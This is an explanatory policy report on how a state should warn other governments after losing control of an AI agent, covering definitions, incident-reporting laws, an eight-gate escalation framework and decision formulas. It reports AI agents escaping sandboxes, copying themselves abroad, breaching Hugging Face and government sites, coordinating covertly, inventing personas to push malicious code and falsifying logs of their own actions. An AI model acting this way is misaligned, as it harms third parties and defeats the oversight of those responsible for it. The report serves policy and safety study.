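# Warning other countries after a state loses control of an AI system

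## What it means to warn other countries about an AI system out of control

An AI agent is a program that works through a task over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser or a command line. If people lose control of an agent and it starts doing damage in other countries, the government of the country it came from has to decide whom to warn and how much to say. The governments that receive the warning have to decide whether to believe it. Governments have little settled practice for this, although the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

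In a hypothetical case, a contractor in country A runs an AI agent for the government to probe the government's own networks for weak points. One night the agent rents servers in several other countries, copies itself onto them and keeps working from there. By morning some of the copies are entering company and government networks in country B. Nobody in country A ordered this. Network defenders in country B can see an intruder but can't tell who sent it or why.

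### Five terms

News reports tend to run together several things that could happen that night and the next day.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | An event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unintended action causes harm or nearly does | The agent enters a network in country B, or tries to and fails |
| Loss of control | One or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | The contractor shuts down its own machines, the copies abroad carry on, and stopping them would mean shutting down networks that people depend on |
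| Incident reporting | A company's duty or practice of telling its own government about an incident | The contractor tells the ministry that hired it |
| Notification | A message by which one government tells another that an incident has happened or is under way | Country A's government tells country B's |
| Crisis communication | The exchange between governments that follows a warning or a detected event, while decisions are still open | Country B asks whether the agent is a weapon and how to block it, and country A answers |

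The strict definition of loss of control used here follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the science by an international group of experts. That report distinguishes loss of control from present-day cases in which AI systems do things their operators did not want, so most of what the press calls "rogue AI" is only an AI incident.

Other definitions set different thresholds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", which seems to exclude cases where the path is clear but ruinously expensive. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, include any situation where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially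 catastrophic results. A United Nations scientific panel asks whether humans can reliably direct, constrain or stop the system, according to Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control*. The same article quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and gave OpenAI's agents as the example. His use of the term fits the UN panel's wording much better than the stricter wording of the Singapore Consensus.

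*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) deals with the disagreement by grading events on two scales, one for how many people are harmed and how badly, and the other for how hard the event is to interrupt. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The agent from country A is a deviation if administrators in country B remove it by the afternoon, and it becomes bounded loss of control if the copies keep coming back for weeks and the damage mounts. Stix and colleagues worry that without an agreed definition people will raise false alarms over lesser events. Warnings between governments face a further difficulty because the sender and the receiver may define "loss of control"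 differently.

Nobody knows how hard it will be to regain control until they have tried, so a government that warns early will nearly always be describing an AI incident that might turn into loss of control. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about defence systems in Eurasia Review, proposes a test that gives an answer sooner. Under this test, control of an operation has failed when the accountable people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside the system's authorised scope within the time the mission allows. The test does not require proof that the machine meant to defy anyone. In the example, country A would fail it when the contractor ordered the agent to stop and the copies abroad kept running.

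Notification also depends on incident reporting, because a government can only pass on what it knows. California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must report. US federal contractors have 72 hours to report cyber incidents. Such duties may not always work well. Collins (2026), in *It's 100 percent a national security threat*, reported that an Accenture contractor had connected an AI agent to a Pentagon network and then sent data to a high-risk website. *Claude с правами админа*, RBC-Ukraine's summary of an investigation by Wired, adds that the data included passwords and a detailed map of the network. According to Wired's sources, Accenture at first told the government nothing, and the security hole went unfixed for two months. Accenture calls the accusations groundless and says it met its contractual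 obligations; the Pentagon declined to comment. If the sources are right, the US government had no report from Accenture to pass on while the company kept quiet.

### Whose system it is

"A state's AI system" can mean a system run by the armed forces or an intelligence service. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that show the US military trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. The plans call for agents that copy themselves and work with minimal human supervision, according to *Потеря контроля*, RBC-Ukraine's summary of the article. Such an agent resembles the one in the example, except that someone in government chose the first target. If it spread past that target, the government would have to explain both the accident and the weapon in its warning, which is much harder than admitting that a contractor's test went wrong.

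The phrase can also cover a private company's model for which other countries hold the state responsible. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for its own organs and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A company doesn't fall into either category just by having its offices in the state. This distinction may matter little politically, because country B's government will want to know why country A's regulators allowed the loss of control, and country A's government is the only one it can ask.

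The contractor in the example falls between the two, as a private firm doing government work, and the model it runs may come from a company in yet another country. *Incident Report* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, describes a real case with a similar mixture. AISI ran agents built on models from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that the agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI had set the task and switched on the internet access.

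### Rivals, allies and other affected countries

What a warning does depends on who receives it.

If country B is a rival of country A, the warning is most valuable for helping it avoid retaliating by mistake. An unexplained intrusion traced to a government contractor looks like espionage or the first stage of an attack, and the warning gives country B another explanation before it responds. But country B also learns that country A has lost control of an AI system and is busy dealing with it, and might use that time to press an advantage elsewhere. A list of the servers that hold copies of the agent would help country B shut them down, but country B could also use the list to find a working copy to study or use.

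Allies can do more about the agent itself. They are more likely to believe the message, and they can seize servers, search their own logs and compare traces with country A's investigators. They can also exploit the admission, though more quietly, for instance by cutting country A's contractors off from shared networks or demanding a say in what those contractors run.

The agent has also reached some countries that are neither. It reached them by chance, because rented servers were cheap there or because their hospitals use software with a flaw it could exploit. Some will have a small cyber agency and no regular contact with country A's security services. They need a plain description of what to look for and what to switch off more than they need an explanation of intent.

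### Why one country cannot contain it alone

An AI system runs on machines located in some country's territory, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its response plan on that fact. A system out of control depends on data centres, networks and electricity, and in the longer term on factories and robots. Containing it means cutting off its access to them. Country A's government can order its contractor to shut the system down and can disconnect data centres on its own soil, but it has no authority over a data centre in country B.

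Containing most of the copies is not enough. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops the damage, from neutralisation, which removes the threat, and argues that lifting the first before finishing the second brings back the original problem. In one thought experiment, a system has split its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hidden the pieces on people's phones and home computers. A small program monitors the news and reassembles the system when it finds signs that governments are relaxing their measures. Gruetzemacher grants that a model running in that way would be very slow. But the spread can also restart in a simpler way, from a single server left running in a country that nobody asked to shut down its copies.

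So country A can ask for help, or it can break into the foreign machines itself. Gruetzemacher describes the alternative to coordination as "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty", then leaves the geopolitics aside. Breaking in is a problem because country B already has one intruder that can be traced to country A. It would then have a second, which, unlike the first, would be acting on the orders of country A's government.

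Requests to other countries work best soon after an escape, during what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window. In this short phase, a capable system still depends on machines that investigators can identify and has not yet built up spare copies. But these are also the hours when country A knows least about what has happened. Once the window closes, the options get cruder, up to shutting down networks or power across several countries at once. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to negotiate procedures for joint shutdowns in advance, at least for accidents in which no system is working against them.

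The British government has reached a similar view. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament in September, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), called the risks "inherently transnational" and said no country could address them alone. Narayan also announced £115 million for two programmes, one of which will build a government capability for responding to incidents with AI agents.

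The argument applies only to a system that has spread, and the help from abroad need not come from a government. After its own incident, AISI worked directly with GitHub, an American company that hosts software projects, to remove what the agents had left behind. In the example, country A should probably first call the companies that rented out the servers, since a cloud provider can close an account in every country where it operates. This approach stops working once copies are inside country B's ministries or hosted by a provider that answers only to country B's authorities.

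### What has happened so far

The public cases involve agents built by companies. Conger, Swanson and Kang report in *OpenAI’s systems meddled with US government sites after going rogue* that agents made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have hacked or tried to breach companies, universities and government organisations, and that in every case the maker found out only afterwards. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July. OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian government health website in June, and they tried and failed to hack the US Education Department's site. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real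 organisations.

None of these accounts describes a model that copied itself to servers abroad and outlasted its operators' efforts to stop it, which would turn the example into loss of control. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that models could not yet reliably do parts of this, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. That judgement predates the summer, and by September Narayan could list an agent that had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, and hundreds of agents that had coordinated over several days. Narayan added that all the incidents arose in testing or development, and that existing good security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them.

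*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is more sceptical. It finds loss of control scenarios only weakly plausible but supports continued monitoring, partly because clearer concepts and better measurement make both overreaction and inaction less likely. A state needs to be able to warn other countries even in less extreme cases, because if its agent enters a foreign ministry's network, it has to explain the intrusion even if an administrator can remove the agent in an hour.

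No government appears to have acknowledged losing control of one of its own AI systems. The closest case is the AISI incident. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. One agent had tried to get malicious code into a public software project and had invented several people to persuade its maintainer to accept it, but a human reviewer refused. The institute found that agents had gone after real targets in 10 of the test's 122 runs, taking 19 separate actions in total. It ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm.

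That was an AI incident by the strict definition. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so the agents had not broken out of anything. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed, which makes the quick ending less reassuring.

The institute told GitHub and other affected parties before it told the public, and it may also have told another government. In a comment on Schneier's blog post about the case, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), a reader who summarised the institute's technical report listed CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, among the bodies that the institute brought in. A reader's comment is weak evidence. If it is accurate, such a message was about as easy to send as it could be, because it passed between the testing bodies of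 two friendly countries and concerned models made in one of them.

The lack of any public admission is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong with military and intelligence systems. These programmes are secret, and a government that had lost control of a system would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

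## When an incident should be reported to other governments

Before a government can warn anyone abroad, the developer has to notice that something is wrong, work out what happened and tell its own government. Officials then have to judge whether the incident concerns other countries. In the best-documented case, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, most of the delay occurred within the company whose agents carried it out.

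### From the first alert to the White House

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, a computing environment with no intended route to the internet, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Some agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later sent investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents traded messages on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

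The investigators looked mainly at the week of 7 to 13 July, and their remit did not include OpenAI's handling of the incident. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report, which METR did not check.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get around the block on internet access | A team inside OpenAI, which saw some of it at about that time |
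| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags odd network activity; on-call staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test run | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal system, and switch it off; testing resumes two days later | OpenAI's security staff, and from 6 July the maker of the flawed software |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intruder early the following week |
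| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice, having already gone to the police | Law enforcement and the public, though not whose agents they were |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the break-in to its own test and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its role | Everyone |
| 23 July | An official confirms that the president's technology adviser has had a briefing | The White House, at the latest |

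OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to realise that its agents were responsible. On 17 July it wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the unidentified attacker had accessed OpenAI's data. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the break-in to its agents in about a day, partly because Hugging Face had done its own investigation and the two companies could compare stolen credentials and find that they matched.

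The earlier alerts are more troubling than those nine days. OpenAI's staff had seen agents misbehave three times since May, and each time they dealt with the immediate problem. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that agents were communicating with one another or why it mattered.

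The US government first heard about the attack from the victim, Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from end to end. By then the company had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Paganini (2026), summarising a Reuters investigation, adds that the FBI knew of the break-in long before OpenAI realised what had happened. So for several days American officials had a report of an attack by an AI system but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI said it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, but did not say when. Rozen reported for Reuters on 23 July that the adviser, Michael Kratsios, was monitoring the situation.

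No public account mentions the last step, a message from Washington to another government. Washington may have had little to report, since both companies are American and the known damage was small. The previous month's breach of an Australian government health website, however, clearly concerned another state.

An early warning about the Hugging Face incident would also have got the motive wrong. In July, the accepted explanation was that the agents had wanted the answers to their test. Five weeks later, METR's investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The investigators also found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions and had succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though the falsified passages were short. A government that passed on the company's logs in the first few days would still have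 been vouching for evidence that the agents had tampered with.

### What companies have to report

Hugging Face went to the police and OpenAI went public, but it is doubtful that any AI law obliged OpenAI to report the incident.

California's SB 53 comes closest. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the largest developers reach. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

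- someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- the developer loses control of the model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

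The first three categories apply only after harm has occurred. If a model copied itself onto servers on three continents without deceiving its developer, the developer would not have to report it to California until someone was hurt. Legislators chose this limit, and an analysis for the California Assembly lists an amendment that narrowed certain categories to incidents that result in harm. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same four categories.

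The remaining category is deception. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) went through its conditions and found it uncertain whether the Hugging Face case met each one. The paper dates from July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's later evidence of falsified records makes deception easier to argue, but the condition about catastrophic risk is still hard to meet, because the break-in injured nobody and cost little. The law also excludes tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests in saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

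Even if the law had clearly required OpenAI to report the incident, the report could have come late and contained very little. A developer has 15 days to report after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. If the 15 days began on 20 July, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August, three weeks after the break-in ended. The developer has to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The report goes to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to the federal government but doesn't have to. The law doesn't list foreign governments as recipients.

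California may change its reporting law. A panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom has recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. OpenAI has also asked for the law to cover models that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That change would make the Hugging Face incident reportable even if no one was injured.

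In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they happened. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. This rule, too, generally applies only after harm has occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for companies that make the most capable models, goes further by giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company. This code fits the agent from country A better than the other rules do.

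US federal rules require less. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the Trump administration's framework for advanced models had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that models cause before release. The White House was not making the framework public. The 72-hour rule for cyber incidents still applies to contractors, so an American contractor in country A's position might have to report an incident under cybersecurity law even though no federal AI rule would require it.

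China's National Emergency Response Plan, revised in 2025, includes AI security among the risks that officials have to prepare for. The plan applies to state bodies and has them handle AI accidents through the same system as other emergencies, so the leadership could learn of an incident quickly once an official knows of it. But the plan does not require developers to disclose incidents.

### Eight questions for deciding whether to tell other countries

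None of these laws specifies when a government should contact another one. A 2025 report by Somani and colleagues for the research organisation RAND found that no clear thresholds existed for escalating a loss of control incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues tried to supply some in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026). Their framework is a flowchart of eight questions, or gates, which an official works through in order. It has three possible outcomes: "escalate" means that governments need to act together, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed.

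Gate 1 tests whether an AI system was a cause of the incident, and how confident anyone can be about that. Gate 2 tests whether existing law puts the incident out of scope, as it often does for military systems. The team accepts the exclusions regulators have already made and proposes none of its own. A case that fails either gate is discarded.

Under Gate 3, a case escalates at once, even if no harm has been shown, when a model has helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, when a model's weights have leaked, or when the developer has lost control. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, explain that in these cases there is little time to intervene and no single organisation can see the whole path from the first failure to the damage. International health rules similarly require notification of even a single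 case of smallpox.

All other incidents go on to gate 4, where officials look for earlier incidents with the same root cause within a set period. If they find any, they assess the whole group together. At gate 5, they check whether a recognised kind of harm has occurred and reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale. At gate 6, they check whether containing the incident takes several countries. An incident that meets the tests at both gates 5 and 6 is escalated, while one that meets only the test at gate 6 normally leads to an alert.

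Gate 7 tests for permanent damage in one country that affects others. Officials check in turn whether people can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems and return society to its earlier state. Gate 8 covers near misses that reveal a weakness other developers or countries may share, and these become alerts.

Gomez and colleagues considered intent as a criterion, along with 26 others, but dropped it because officials can rarely establish intent in the first hours and don't need it to decide whether to coordinate. The Hugging Face case supports their decision, because the agents' motive took a long time to establish.

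### How the framework did on ten incidents

The team asked whether the framework would have escalated each of ten incidents, at which gate, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied the details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer changed.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A group linked to China uses an AI coding tool to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
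| Thousands of people use Grok to make sexualised images of others without consent | Escalate |
| Researchers find an exposed database at a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stop an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role is unconfirmed | Discard |
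| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to alert the authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds fake news made with AI | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network plants propaganda for AI models to absorb in training | Escalate |

The coding agent was the test's loss of control case, yet it was rated only an alert, even though gate 3 escalates any case in which the developer has lost control. The published test does not explain the result gate by gate, but the reason may be that nobody had identified the agent's operator or its underlying model. Nobody could therefore show that the agent had escaped anyone's control, and it might have been doing what its owner wanted. Without gate 3, the case was an attack on one person's reputation, which falls well short of severe harm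 but is still a warning sign that others should hear about. If this reading is right, the framework's most important trigger depends on a fact that only the operator knows, and an operator with something to hide can keep a case at "alert" by staying silent.

The test provides modest evidence because it covers only ten cases and the people who designed the framework also applied it. They say that other assessors might judge some steps differently. In two of the escalated cases, the Grok images and the distressed chatbot users, no single category of harm reached level 4 on the scale, but the team treated both as severe after grouping the individual events. That judgement about the harm seems sensible to me, but it shows that the scale did not determine the decision.

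The test was more useful for exposing weaknesses in existing laws. Gomez and colleagues found that both SB 53 and the EU AI Act usually require a report only after harm occurs, which is a poor fit for a leaked or escaped model because the developer sees the escape and somebody else sees the damage. Both laws also assess incidents one at a time, whereas EU rules for banks and other financial firms require them to add up computer failures that share a cause. OpenAI's staff likewise handled the alerts of May, June and July separately.

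Other thresholds are hard to apply under pressure. A developer can't easily decide within a day whether an incident breaches "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". SB 53's numbers are clear, but so high that a serious breach affecting 10,000 people would fall below them. The financial rules again do better because they set measurable limits, such as 100,000 affected clients, an outage of more than 24 hours or effects in two member states. The last fault concerns harms with no clear beginning, such as the slow effect of chatbots on vulnerable users. For these, the team proposes that governments watch for an abnormal rise above an agreed baseline. This fault matters less for loss of control, because an escaped agent is a distinct event.

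### The agent from country A

The morning after the escape, the contractor in country A can answer gate 1 from its own logs. Country B can't, so only country A can start the process.

If country A treats the agent as a military or intelligence tool, an official who follows the existing exclusions would discard the case at gate 2, before anyone asks whether the agent has escaped. Such exclusions are common. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. These exclusions make sense in a law that regulates products, but in a framework for warning other countries they remove some of the most dangerous cases, so it would be better to put gate 3 first.

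Suppose the case is still a candidate for reporting because the agent was testing civilian networks. The contractor orders the agent to stop, but its copies abroad keep running. Gate 3 therefore applies, and country A should escalate that morning, before it knows what the copies have damaged.

If the stop order works within the hour, country A has regained control, nobody has suffered severe harm, and only a few rented servers still need to be cleaned up. The case is then treated as an alert, and country B gets a description of the intrusion and the addresses of the servers. The same events can therefore lead to any of the three outcomes, depending on who owned the agent and whether the stop order worked.

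### Where to set the trigger

A low threshold for reporting catches more emergencies early but produces more false alarms. Comparing the expected harms supports a fairly low one. Let *p* be the chance that an incident will grow into something no country can contain alone, *F* the harm from a needless warning and *L* the harm from a late one. Warning is worthwhile when *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*). If a late warning does 50 times as much harm as a needless one, a government should warn once the probability reaches just under 2%.

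This sum is weak because *F* doesn't stay fixed. Each false alarm makes the next warning easier to ignore, and there could be many false alarms. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's lawsuit, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, 27 of which it had disclosed. These are losses of control in the loose sense, and most may never have affected another country. But an official who read gate 3 literally would escalate all of them, and they come from a single company. A foreign ministry that had received 80 urgent messages about contained laboratory accidents would probably pay little attention to the next one.

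The failures of a high reporting threshold are harder to notice because no warning is sent. A rule that requires a report only after death or a billion dollars of damage would never cover the Hugging Face break-in. If an agent were quietly copying itself, the rule also wouldn't require a warning during the hours when other countries could still find most of the copies.

Governments could distinguish between an alert and an escalation, and tie each to something the operator can observe. An alert, a short technical message between cyber agencies, could follow whenever an agent has acted without permission on a machine in another country. It would take little effort to send and have little consequence if ignored. Escalation could follow when the agent has also kept running after an order to stop. Neither condition requires proof of harm or intent. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar approach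 for companies, which would send a brief notice first and the details later when writing a full report would interfere with containment. The incident channel between the United States and China has no published trigger for either an alert or an escalation.

Companies should have to report an incident to their own government at an earlier stage than that government reports it to anyone else. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet by 26 May, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. That was too early to warn a foreign government about a particular danger, but a report then would have let American officials ask what else the agents were doing. Officials may struggle to get such details later. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that California alleges OpenAI refused to give the state's investigators full information about the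 incidents the company knew of. OpenAI told CBS News that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and that every major AI lab has identified the same problem.

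## What a government gains and loses by warning

Suppose the contractor has told country A's government that its agent is running abroad outside its control, and that the copies kept running after the order to stop. Officials must then weigh how warning country B would affect their own country. An agreed trigger might oblige them to send a warning, but a government that expects to lose by sending it can usually find a reason to delay.

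### What the sender stands to gain

The most direct gain is help, since country B can shut down servers that country A has no authority over. The value of that help depends on how bad the escape is. Gruetzemacher separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. If country A can still regain control, an early warning may save much of the cost. If it can't, Gruetzemacher advises investing at once in giving the system less to attack, and a warning would at least let country B start sooner.

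A warning also makes it less likely that country B will mistake the accident for an attack. Governments usually assume that somebody ordered a hack. In *US v China*, an opinion piece in The Straits Times, Alpert argues that an OpenAI model's intrusion into Australian government servers raised the prospect of hostile acts with no political decision behind them. Nobody ordered the intrusion by country A's agent either, and on the first morning only country A can explain this.

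A government also gets some credit for candour, mainly when the incident would have become public anyway. An agent leaves traces on other people's machines, and those people can publish what they find, as Hugging Face did before it knew whose agents had broken in. Governments have tried to conceal accidents before, as at Chernobyl. But a government that stays silent can't choose the day the news breaks. Alpert notes that the Australian story broke on the second day of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington.

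### What it stands to lose

If the agent is a secret hacking tool, a useful warning shows country B how the tool gets in, and country B's defenders can then close that route for good. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) addresses a similar objection to its proposal for requiring governments to notify legislatures about certain offensive operations by autonomous systems. It answers that a notification need only confirm that an internal review took place and give its conclusion, while the evidence stays secret. This works for a parliament that wants to know whether someone checked, but less well for a network administrator in country B, who needs the technical details that country A most wants to keep secret.

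The warning may also invite theft or sabotage. Country B might keep a copy of the agent, and it might also use the confusion to attack country A's AI industry to slow it down. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) examines the danger of such an attack through a game called Breakwater.

A more ordinary worry is that companies in country B may use the warning to claim compensation, since it puts on record that country A's contractor caused the damage. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested making companies more willing to report by offering safe harbours, which are legal protections for those who disclose a risk early. Country A could offer its contractor such protection under its own law, but it couldn't stop a court in country B from hearing a claim. It could also word the warning to avoid admitting legal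 responsibility, though the facts in it would still help a claimant.

A warning may also cause a backlash at home if it leaks or the foreign government publishes it. RAND ran seven games between June 2025 and April 2026 in which China exploited Americans' grievances about AI, including its safety, before physically attacking AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players concluded the propaganda worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. A real admission that an AI system had escaped would give propagandists better material than anything they used in the games.

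Finally, the warning may turn out to be a false alarm. Country A would then have suffered most of these losses for nothing, and other countries would take its next warning less seriously.

### How the listener changes the sum

Most of these gains and costs depend on whether country B is an ally or a rival.

| | If country B is an ally | If country B is a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Help with containment | Likely, and may include shared logs and joint work | Uncertain, though nobody else can act on its territory |
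| Less risk that it suspects an attack | A small gain, because it would probably ask first | Potentially the largest gain |
| Credit for candour | Protects access to shared networks and intelligence | Modest, and only if it believes the message |
| Exposing a secret capability | Tolerable if it already knows of the tool, embarrassing if it was a target | It learns what to defend against |
| Theft or sabotage | Low risk, though it may keep a copy to study | High risk |
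| Liability | Claims may go through the courts or a quiet settlement | It may also use the admission as political leverage |
| Panic at home | It has reasons to keep the message confidential | It may publish the message |
| False alarm | It will probably forgive a few | It may suspect a trick and discount the next warning |

A government can reduce what it loses by warning if it tells some countries more than others. The workshop's participants favoured sharing general findings widely while keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Country A could send every country a list of affected servers and signs of intrusion, and give only allies the details of how the agent works. This is a problem when most of the agent's copies are running in a rival's data centres, because the rival then needs those details more than the allies do.

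Rivals can share an interest in stopping a runaway AI system. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) considers five security problems that very advanced AI might create, and whether each pushes the two countries towards conflict, competition or cooperation. It lists cooperation alone for only two: "artificial entities with agency", meaning AI systems that act on their own, and AI that helps non-experts build weapons of mass destruction. The paper also describes deep suspicion on both sides, so a shared interest may not be enough to get either government to send a warning. Beijing may at least recognise the subject of one. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) cites the inclusion of AI security in China's national emergency plan as evidence that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks.

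Officials of the same government may also disagree about how much a rival would gain from the news. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND scenario, played six times, in which American players learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) within a year. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. The exercise didn't involve a warning, but the first group would presumably have expected to lose much more by sending one.

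### A simple rule

The sum for setting a trigger weighed the harm from a late warning against the harm from a needless one. A government deciding whether to send a particular warning will also consider what happens if it keeps quiet and the truth comes out. It should warn if

*pB* + *qR* > *C*

where

- *p* is the chance that the incident will harm the other state;
- *B* is the loss that an early warning averts if it does;
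- *q* is the chance that the other state discovers the silence;
- *R* is the cost to the sender of that discovery;
- *C* is the cost of warning, including everything listed above from exposed secrets to a false alarm.

The left side is the government's expected loss from staying silent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p* = 0.03, *B* = 20, *q* = 0.3, *R* = 2 and *C* = 1, where one unit is what country A loses by giving one warning. The danger to country B contributes 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 and the risk of discovery contributes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The total is 1.2, which is more than 1, so country A warns. If nobody could discover the silence, the total would be 0.6 and country A would not warn.

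Small changes in these numbers can reverse the decision.

| Illustrative case | *pB* | *qR* | *C* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | Warn |
| No chance of discovery | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | Stay silent |
| Country A counts only half of the loss averted | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | Stay silent |
| An ally, with *C* at 0.5 and no chance of discovery | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | Warn |
| A rival, with *C* at 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | Stay silent |
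| The same rival, with *B* at 40 because a warning may also prevent mistaken retaliation | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | Warn |

The third case matters because *B* is mostly a loss to other countries. A generous government counts all of that loss, while a selfish one counts only the part that comes back to it, for example through retaliation or because the copies spread home again. The selfish government's decision therefore depends mostly on the risk of discovery. With the starting numbers, country A stays silent once *q* falls below 0.2. If country B gets better at tracing intrusions, country A has more reason to admit what happened.

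If Country B punishes an admission as harshly as a cover-up, staying silent can seem safer, because a government that says nothing might escape punishment altogether. Country B can encourage warnings by punishing governments that admit to an accident less harshly than those it catches hiding one. But that is hard to promise in advance when the victims may include hospitals.

### What the rule leaves out

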